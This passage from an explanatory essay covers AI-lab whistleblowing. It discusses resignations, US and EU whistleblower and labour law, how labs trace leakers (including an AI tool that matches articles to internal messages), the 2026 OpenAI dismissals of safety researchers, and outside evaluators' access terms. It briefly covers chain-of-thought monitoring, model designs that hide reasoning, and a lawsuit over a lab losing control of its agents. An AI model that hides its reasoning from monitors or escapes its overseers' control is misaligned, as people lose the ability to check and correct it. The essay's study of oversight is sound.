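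He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He also said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. This makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote the company, although he still owned equity in OpenAI.

The most useful evidence came from three colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for ensuring that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, does what people want. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly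 accurate". Their statements directly support Coxon's claim about what insiders believe. They are opinions from people whose job is to study the problem, but they don't show that the 10% estimate is right.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared that with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. He suggests that growing public anger about data centres had made the audience receptive, and that visible support then attracted more support. This explanation is close to Granovetter's model and likewise implies that the size of the response is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

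Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Coxon testified before the New York City Council the following month.

### Whether critics should stay

One objection to resigning, raised by Hirschman, is that an organisation can lose its best critics this way. In the threshold example, if the person with a threshold of 0 has left, nobody else signs.

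How serious this loss is depends on what the person could have achieved by staying. Leike ran a team, chose its research and could argue with executives over its resources, so OpenAI lost a good deal when he left. Coxon had much less influence. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* quotes a former colleague who called him a "normal researcher". He says he raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to safety work at Anthropic, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the race. It's hard to see how he could have reached two senators in two days from inside the company.

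People who leave can also make it easier for others to speak. Hubinger, Marks and Benton might not have posted their views that week if Coxon had stayed. Former employees can be the first to sign a letter, and most of the named signatories of the Right to Warn letter were former employees. But they gradually lose touch with what the lab is doing. Coxon can describe Anthropic as it was in September 2026, but he won't know if somebody skips a test next year.

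The objection is therefore strongest when someone with real authority resigns quietly, and weakest when someone resigns publicly after managers have heard the complaint and carried on. Rotblat's case fits neither description neatly, because he left quietly but staying might not have helped. Szilard stayed, and his petition failed too.

### When US labour law protects a joint letter

An employee who signs a letter and stays at the company may have some legal protection. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, unionised or not, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". An employer that dismisses someone for protected joint action commits an unfair labour practice, and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, can order it to reinstate the employee with back pay. The employee normally has six months to file a charge.

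In 1959, seven non-union machinists at Washington Aluminum in Baltimore walked out because their workshop was bitterly cold, and the company fired them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that the National Labor Relations Act protected them because they had acted together over their own working conditions.

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act may not protect employees who raise concerns about danger to the public. In a 2004 case, two nurses at a nursing home in Orchard Park, New York, had called a state hotline about excessive heat. The National Labor Relations Board held that section 7 did not protect the call because the nurses made it out of concern for the residents and not about their own working conditions. This distinction is a serious problem for AI staff, because a researcher who fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is worried about everybody, and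 only incidentally about employees. The Board's members change with administrations, so a later Board could take a broader view.

Employees who publicly criticise their employer's product can also risk dismissal. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets did not mention it.

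Under these decisions, the Right to Warn letter probably had a better claim to protection than "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories asked companies to stop silencing staff and punishing them for speaking, and both practices concern terms of employment. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for international tools to pace AI development, which has a much weaker connection to anyone's job. Our engineer could strengthen her letter's claim by adding a demand that no employee be required to approve a test that nobody ran, or be punished for refusing. The demand would have to be sincere, and the Board could still treat the rest of the letter as a matter of public policy.

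The Act also excludes supervisors. It defines them as people who use independent judgement on the employer's behalf to hire, dismiss, discipline or responsibly direct others, among other powers. The Supreme Court has excluded managers who make company policy as well. Job titles don't decide who is excluded, so a senior scientist with no staff may still count as an employee. But the head of a safety team who assigns its work and recommends dismissals could easily fall outside the Act, as could many of the people whose signatures make an open letter influential.

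## Leaks to the press and how companies trace them

A leak can give readers the facts behind the opinions usually found in resignation posts. The engineer who found the empty results folder could send a reporter the screenshot without resigning. Before he publishes, they have to agree on how he may use it, and he has to verify that it is genuine.

### From source to story

American journalists mostly use four terms for these agreements. Reporters define them slightly differently, so a careful source asks what the reporter means.

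| Term | What the reporter may publish | What readers of the engineer's story would see |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Everything, with the source's name | Her name and her words |
| On background | The information, with a description they agree on | "An employee familiar with the lab's testing" |
| Deep background | The information, attributed to nobody | A statement that the lab skipped the test |
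| Off the record | Nothing, unless he gets it from somebody else | Nothing yet, though he now knows what to ask other people |

A source has to agree on terms with a reporter before she shares any information. If she describes an internal folder and then says that this was off the record, most reporters would feel free to publish it. They also need to agree on how the article will describe her, because "a member of the evaluation team" wouldn't hide her identity if the team has only three people.

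The reporter then looks for confirmation from someone who didn't learn about the folder from her. The Reuters story about security complaints at OpenAI, which The Indian Express carried, attributes some claims to five people and others to only one, so readers can see which have the most support. But five people who all heard the story from the same engineer are hardly better than one, and Sutskever's memo about Altman had the same weakness.

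Shortly before publication, a reporter normally tells the company what the story will say and asks for a reply. The company can then correct a mistake, deny the story or do something about the problem. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced on its blog that it was planning its next "internal security sprint", though it may have intended to do so anyway.

Asking an organization to confirm that a leaked document is real can expose the source. In 2017, journalists at The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a secret National Security Agency report to check that it was real. Creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed it and carried it out. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer about something else. A judge sentenced her to 63 months in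 prison.

### What a reporter can promise

American courts may award damages to a source if a newspaper breaks a reporter's promise not to name them. In 1982, two Minnesota newspapers named Dan Cohen, a political campaign worker, as a source after their reporters had promised him confidentiality. He lost his job the same day. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that freedom of the press did not bar his claim, and he eventually won $200,000.

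Even if a reporter promises a source confidentiality, a court may order the reporter to testify. In 1972, the Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* that the Constitution gives reporters no right to refuse a grand jury's questions about their sources. Congress has never passed a shield law, which would let journalists keep sources secret. Judith Miller of the *New York Times* spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to testify about a source. In April 2025, the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had sharply limited subpoenas (legal orders for evidence) to journalists in leak investigations.

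Almost every state protects reporters to some degree from having to name their sources, through a statute or court decisions. California's constitution bars its courts from holding a journalist in contempt for refusing to do so. The protection is weaker and depends more on the judge in federal court, where a prosecutor would bring charges and a company can bring a trade-secret suit.

In 2004, two websites published details of an unreleased Apple audio device. Apple sued the unknown leakers and tried to get one site's messages from its email provider. A California appeals court blocked the attempt in 2006, holding that the state's shield law for journalists covered the websites and that a federal privacy law barred the provider from handing over messages in a civil case. An AI lab that wanted a reporter's emails would face the same obstacles in California, but it can read its employees' work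 email without a subpoena.

### Four kinds of information

What a leak reveals affects both its value to the public and the harm it can do. Leaks about misconduct are the easiest to defend. In August 2025, for example, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, about 200 pages long, that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversations. Meta has no legitimate interest in hiding such a rule from parents.

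Leaks about safety practice often concern lawful conduct, but they let the public check whether a company is keeping its promises. The accounts of OpenAI's shortened safety tests are an example. According to AIWI, testers said they had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into an earlier six-month evaluation. If so, a test lasting days could easily miss such capabilities.

Strategy leaks reveal a company's plans, finances and internal politics. In May 2025, for example, anonymous engineers said that Meta's large Llama 4 Behemoth model was not ready for release. This probably mattered more to investors and competitors than to people worried about safety. But the same engineers also claimed that Meta had submitted a specially tuned model to public benchmarks, which raised a question of honesty.

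Leaks of technical design usually help competitors more than the public. In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said were the size, structure and training cost of GPT-4. OpenAI has never confirmed the details. Most readers couldn't use them, but a rival with enough computing power could learn which approach to try.

One document can contain several of these kinds of information. If our engineer sent the reporter the full evaluation plan, she would have to trust him to describe the missing test and leave out the method.

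### Leaks against espionage

A leaker wants to inform the public, while someone spying for a foreign government or a rival company wants to inform only that client, without the employer ever noticing. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 charges against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, fit the second description. According to the department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he was secretly working for two technology companies in China while he took files on Google's AI systems. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

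The October 2026 case at OpenAI is much less clear. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer there since July 2025, of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, security staff found it on 30 September, two days after investigators think he installed it. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors said in court papers that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that they also argued that recording the meetings was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both.

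These are allegations, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. He is charged with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and is not charged with espionage. In November, prosecutors said they were not aware of any evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* also reported that a prosecutor told the same hearing that investigators had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin,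 2026) reports that the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to seek a delay.

Nobody has publicly claimed that the recordings were meant for a journalist, and that purpose would not be a defence to this charge. Federal law forbids secretly recording other people's private conversations, so our engineer could face the same charge if she hid a recorder to capture executives discussing the skipped test. A reporter who took no part in making the recording could often publish it legally.

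### AIWI's database of disclosures

AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, built the largest public collection of AI insiders' disclosures. When AIWI last updated it in March 2026, it contained 22 cases, six with named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous ones about AI safety.

Seven of the 16 stories concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. None concerns Google DeepMind. The stories appeared in outlets including Reuters, the *Financial Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, Business Insider and The Information. The number of sources per story ranged from one to more than 30.

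AIWI's list gives no selection criteria, and AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers, has a reason to prefer cases in which speaking out mattered. AIWI also says it did not contact the companies to corroborate the accounts.

The database's main limitation is that every case in it became a published story, and choosing cases more carefully would not fix this. For each one, an insider had to decide to talk, a reporter had to confirm the account and an editor had to think people would read it. The database therefore omits warnings that reporters couldn't confirm and warnings that managers acted on, so it can't show how often internal channels fail. AIWI did find, though, that insiders had tried those channels first in most of its cases.

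The company totals are also poor measures of how much staff leak, partly because the sources in at least two of the xAI cases were mainly people in or around the government. Google DeepMind's absence could mean that its staff are content, that they are afraid, or that reporters have better sources elsewhere.

Some of AIWI's claims about what the leaks achieved are stronger than others. Its best example is the Meta document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, which strongly suggests that the leak caused the removal. 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies. AIWI also counts among the leaks' effects a French police raid on xAI's offices soon after a *Washington Post* story in February 2026. But prosecutors in Paris had opened their investigation of Musk's social network X more than a year earlier, so the story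 probably had little to do with the raid.

### How companies look for the source

Companies usually start with access records, which show who opened a file and when. Suppose a newspaper article draws on three internal documents, which 400, 150 and 60 people have opened. Perhaps only four people opened all three. Investigators can then check whether any of the four printed a document, copied it to a personal account or emailed a reporter from work.

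A company can also prepare for leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different version of a document. Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by putting either one or two spaces between the sentences of an email. Each gap has two options, so thirteen gaps give 2¹³ = 8,192 versions, enough to send a different one to each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. The method fails if the reporter paraphrases the email, which is one reason careful reporters avoid publishing documents exactly as they received them.

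AI makes it much easier to search for a paraphrase. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how, when a story about the company appears, OpenAI's security team reportedly gives the article to a custom ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool suggests which files or channels contained the published information and who had access to them. The account comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, and it's unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. The general method is very plausible, since language models are good at matching an article to similar text. OpenAI says it also used its own models to help identify the employee it suspected of planting the recorder.

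Investigators may then seek access to people's own devices. OpenAI asked three researchers it suspected of leaking to unlock their personal phones, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

A match between an article and an employee's files is weak evidence by itself. Suppose one of a lab's 5,000 employees leaked a story about an empty folder, and a matching tool always flags the leaker but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 51 people, so without other evidence each would have only about a 2% chance of being the source. In practice, the tool could also miss the leaker if she had only heard about the folder from a colleague.

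### Staff who have leaked nothing

An employee who objected internally is especially likely to be suspected of a leak. If our engineer complained about the folder on Slack, and a colleague later told a newspaper about it, her messages would closely match the article. Those messages could help her prove retaliation, but they would also make her look like the source. A company could reduce this problem by excluding safety reports from the tool's searches and requiring someone outside the security team to approve each search.

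Leak investigations can also go badly wrong. In 2006, investigators working for the computer maker Hewlett-Packard were looking for the source of stories about its board. They obtained the phone records of directors and nine journalists, sometimes by impersonating them to phone companies. They identified a director as a source, but most of the people whose records they took had leaked nothing. Hewlett-Packard's chairwoman resigned, and the company paid $14.5 million to settle a case brought by California's attorney general.

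There is little direct evidence of how monitoring affects AI researchers. Jon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed US government mass surveillance in June 2013, though reading them was legal. A new monitoring tool may affect lab employees less, because they already expect their employer to keep records of their work accounts, but they also know that the employer can dismiss them. A researcher who thinks a search tool reads every message might raise a worry in person, or not at all, and either choice would leave executives with less evidence of a problem.

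### When the law protects a disclosure to the press

American law gives employees of private companies little protection if they go to a reporter. The leading case is *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann were Boeing auditors who checked the computer controls behind the company's financial reporting. They told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* about problems with those controls, and Boeing fired them in 2007 for giving information to the press without permission.

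Tides and Neumann sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud that protects employees of listed companies who report it. The Act lists the recipients it covers: federal agencies, Congress, and supervisors or others at the company with authority to investigate. The men argued that telling a reporter was a way of getting the information to a regulator, since a news story could prompt one to act. The court disagreed because, under that interpretation, a disclosure to almost anybody would qualify, and Congress would have had no reason to list particular recipients.

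Legislators can protect leaks to the press. Robert MacLean, a US air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from some overnight flights to save money, despite a warning about hijackings. The government dropped the plan and later dismissed him. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that the whistleblower law for federal employees could protect his disclosure because no statute prohibited it. No equivalent law covers engineers at AI companies, although the labour law on joint action may protect them if they talk to a reporter about working conditions.

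Article 15 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects public disclosures, including those made through the press, only if they concern a breach of the EU rules the directive covers and the person reasonably believes the information is true. The person must also meet one of three further conditions.

First, our engineer could report the breach to an authority, either directly or after reporting it internally, and go public if nobody took appropriate action in time. The company has up to three months to respond to an internal report, and the authority has up to three months, or six in justified cases.

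She could also go public immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach posed an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She would probably have a good case if a released model might help somebody make a biological weapon, but a much weaker one if she were worried about a model the lab hopes to build in three years.

Finally, she could bypass the authority if she reasonably feared retaliation for reporting to it, or saw little prospect that it would deal with the breach. The directive's examples are cases where someone may destroy evidence or the authority may be colluding with the company.

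Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive preserves national protections for people who give information directly to the press. Sweden's constitution goes unusually far and generally forbids public authorities from trying to find out who spoke to a journalist. The rule mainly binds public bodies, so a private Swedish lab could still search its internal messages for a leaker, subject to privacy and employment law.

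### Frances Haugen's three recipients

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, photographed tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before leaving in May 2021. She gave documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and Congress, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, alleging that Facebook had misled investors. She expected the company to examine her activity. According to the *Journal*, the last thing she typed into Facebook's internal search bar was a message that she loved the company and wanted to save it.

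The newspaper's reporting produced the quickest change. The *Journal* began publishing its stories on 13 September 2021, and the next day it reported research in which 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the *Journal* had misrepresented the research, and that more girls said Instagram helped than harmed on most of the other problems in the survey. It then released some of the slides with its own comments, which let outsiders compare the two readings. On 27 September, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13.

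Facebook also restricted access to some internal discussion groups on safety and elections, according to the *New York Times*. Employees who had nothing to do with the leak therefore lost access to work that might have helped them.

Congress gave Haugen a public hearing on 5 October, two days after she revealed her name on television. A Facebook executive had already told senators that the company would not retaliate against her for speaking to them. A group of other news organisations then obtained the copies that Congress had received, with names removed, and published many more stories. The hearing helped produce a bill on children's online safety. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

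Haugen could have influenced the final versions of the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, because she gave evidence to European and British legislators in autumn 2021, while they were still revising the texts. AIWI credits her with significantly influencing the introduction of both laws, but this overstates her part. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of the Online Safety Act in May 2021.

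The SEC has not announced any action against the company based on Haugen's complaints. Filing them still helped her, because federal law protects people who report suspected securities violations to the SEC. Under *Tides*, she could not have relied on Sarbanes-Oxley to protect her for what she gave the newspaper.

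## Sharing information with outside safety evaluators

A lab can also tell its staff to give confidential information to outsiders. When it invites an evaluator such as METR to examine a model or an incident, an employee has to answer the evaluator's questions. This is ordinary work unless an answer discloses more than the lab has permitted, which makes it a leak. The permission may be a single sentence, and the employee has to judge, often alone, whether it covers each message in an inquiry that can involve hundreds.

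Suppose the lab tells our engineer to help METR review its biological-weapons tests. A METR researcher asks which tests the team ran, and she tells him that one results folder is empty. He asks why, and she says that the release was running late, which concerns the schedule rather than the tests. He then asks whether the new model's design made the test harder to run, and a full answer would reveal a trade secret. On Saturday he sends another question through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and she answers from her own phone. She could sincerely believe that her instructions covered all her answers, and a security officer could disagree in good faith, believing they covered only the first.

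It gets harder if the researcher has a second role, for example at a group that campaigns on the same issue, because she may have permission to talk to him in only one of those roles. Since METR is a private organisation, not a government agency, she depends mainly on the company's permission and much less on whistleblower law.

### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is the *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint carried.

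Many current AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve researchers' ability to do this. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

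In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without the company's secrets.

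During the same weeks, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI made Korbak the technical point of contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, which gave him a second reason to be in touch with OpenAI staff. Korbak says he and Greenblatt wrote to each other on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

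METR published its findings on 26 August. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he said he worried about starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks, OpenAI told employees that it was investigating the leak. In late September, its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in those chats, a setting that deletes each message from both phones after a chosen time. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings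 at 2 p.m. and fired them.

The researchers posted a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees on 8 October. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They also warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In its statement, which Financial Express reproduced, the company stood by the dismissals and said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described.

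### What each side says

OpenAI's general reason for all three is that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ published, that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has said very little about any of the three individually.

| Researcher | The researcher's account | What OpenAI has said in particular | Not public |
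|---|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | He had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed sensitive details first. On his exit call, OpenAI said he was talking too much to outside safety groups. | It had not approved the use of Signal, which was not the sole reason for the dismissals. | The wording of the permission, and the copy he sent |
| Tomek Korbak | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and gave no examples. | The same point about Signal | Which messages broke which rule |
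| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI said she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had asked it to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. | It had no problem with the access itself. | What the problem was |

Both sides agree that Korbak had permission to talk to METR and that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak defends disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice", but he doesn't claim that OpenAI had approved them. The two sides disagree about whether any confidential information left the company through the three researchers, who all say that it did not. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, and the researchers say they have never received a written explanation.

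The best evidence for Balesni would be the message in which OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, together with the internal and external versions of his proposal, which a reviewer could compare in an afternoon. The best evidence for Korbak would be the list of people and subjects that OpenAI cleared for METR's inquiry. Some of the Signal messages are presumably gone, which hurts Korbak and Balesni as much as OpenAI, because a complete record would be the easiest way to prove that they shared nothing secret. The loss also gives OpenAI a fair reason to object to the disappearing-messages setting, whatever the messages contained, since a company needs records of an inquiry into a serious incident.

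Wang's case should be the simplest to check. If she asked for her access to be removed, there is probably a support ticket, and the email system should have a record of what she opened and when. By her account, no outsider was involved, so her dismissal may have little to do with evaluators. But OpenAI's statement that the access was not the problem does not explain what the problem was.

OpenAI could show all this to a retired judge or another neutral reviewer without publishing any of it. Even a complete record of what the three shared would not fully settle whether OpenAI dismissed them because of their views.

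Greenblatt denies that he was The Information's source and told the *Journal* that he never gives confidential information to reporters. METR, which has since hired him, and Redwood both said they take confidentiality seriously. OpenAI's case against the researchers depends on whether they gave Greenblatt confidential information, which his denial doesn't address, so he and OpenAI could both be telling the truth.

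He was an obvious suspect because he had argued about this subject and was in touch with OpenAI staff, but many other people could have known about the design. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of the Reuters investigation into OpenAI's security, reports that staff could find some research documentation on Slack, on GitHub and in the shared code. OpenAI says it protects its most sensitive projects separately. Nobody has publicly identified the source.

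### Whether an employer can ask to see a personal phone

Section 980 of California's Labor Code, in force since 2013, forbids employers from requiring or asking employees to disclose passwords to their personal social media, open it in the employer's presence or reveal its contents. The section's definition of social media includes email, text messages and instant messages, and therefore Signal chats.

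An exception for investigations lets an employer ask for personal content it reasonably believes is relevant to an allegation of misconduct or lawbreaking, as long as it uses the content only for that investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak, so a request for chats with the man it suspected of passing on secrets probably qualifies, if it had reasonable grounds for suspecting him. A request to scroll through all of someone's conversations would be much harder to defend. It is unclear from the published accounts how far the security officers looked.

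The wording also leaves room for argument about unlocking a phone in front of an investigator. The ban on making employees divulge content mentions the exception, but the ban on making them open an account in the employer's presence does not. OpenAI could answer that the exception applies to every ban because it begins with "Nothing in this section". There is little case law on this.

An employer may not punish an employee for refusing a request that breaks section 980. If the request is lawful, the section does not protect the refusal, and an at-will employee could lose her job over it. She has to decide in the meeting whether to refuse, probably without a lawyer. In that position, our engineer could ask her employer to put the request in writing and limit it to one contact and a range of dates. If she later thought the request was illegal, she would probably have to sue, because under the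 act that created section 980, the state's Labor Commissioner need not investigate violations.

Section 980 does not cover phones and laptops that the company issued. For those, an employer may demand the password.

### The House letter

Representative Greg Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October asking for most of the missing facts. Constantin reports that the letter contained eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

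OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer, though it may have replied privately. It had no legal duty to reply, because a letter from individual members of Congress is not a subpoena. A reply might not have told them much. In an earlier follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar noted that OpenAI had responded to questions about the breach by pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post and reports that were already public.

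Neither side has announced a lawsuit or a settlement over the dismissals. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a case about the company losing control of its agents and a culture that puts growth before safety. The state might seek the researchers' evidence, but the outcome would not necessarily decide whether OpenAI was entitled to dismiss them.

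### Leopold Aschenbrenner's shared document

In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear at the time what information was involved, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, had already been in trouble over his 2023 memo on Chinese espionage. By his account, as thezvi summarises it, human resources called his worry racist and unconstructive, and formally warned him for sending the memo to directors. He says the company also questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before dismissing him.

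In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security measures the world would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he said was normal practice at OpenAI at the time. He said he had checked it first and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the rest, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider this confidential, because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year goal.

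OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure, and it disputes his description of its security. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company could resent the memo and still have a genuine complaint about the document. But if OpenAI told him that the memo led to his dismissal, as he claims, the document alone doesn't explain it.

Both Aschenbrenner and Balesni say they removed the sensitive parts of a document themselves before sending it to outsiders. This is a weak safeguard even when the author is careful and honest, because a researcher usually knows which technical details would help a competitor but may not know that executives regard a planning date as secret. Aschenbrenner says he learned which line the company objected to, so outsiders can form a view of how serious the disclosure was, but they can't do this for the three researchers dismissed in 2026.

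### The access terms since agreed

Anthropic announced a clearer rule two weeks after the dismissals. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may tell the researchers whatever they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (how the company builds its models).

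Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish.

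These terms soon applied to METR's 5 November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep its confidential information from helping rival developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for much of the report, but they can tell which parts from a table METR published of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

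OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, gave readers less information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's premises with an escort and used its devices. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. If the summary doesn't mention a problem, readers therefore can't tell whether the researchers found none or OpenAI removed it.

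On 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan for employee-level access. Balesni later recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, he watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they needed to, given that promise. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi wrote that the access is "nothing like employee level" but welcomed the agreements as a first step. OpenAI says that it expects to deepen the agreements over time and that no standard exists yet for this kind of assessment.

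Apollo's terms reveal the most about evaluators' contact with staff. Its researchers may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). They may not publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report that. Nobody outside OpenAI has access to its internal Slack.

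An attestation can prevent honest mistakes, such as an evaluator publishing one engineer's misunderstanding as fact. Pre-approval also protects employees, because those on the list know they are allowed to talk. But if an engineer isn't on the list, her employer will learn about her concern before the evaluator can discuss it with her.

### A rule that would have settled the October dispute

If Anthropic's published rule had applied at OpenAI, staff would not have been allowed to discuss model designs with METR, one of the points in dispute there. This exclusion has a drawback, because a design that hides a model's reasoning is both a trade secret and the danger that Balesni wanted to discuss. But an evaluator can still learn a lot without knowing the design, by testing whether the model's written reasoning matches its behaviour.

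The summary of Anthropic's rule does not mention private messaging, or outsiders who have two roles. A rule that covered those as well could be short:

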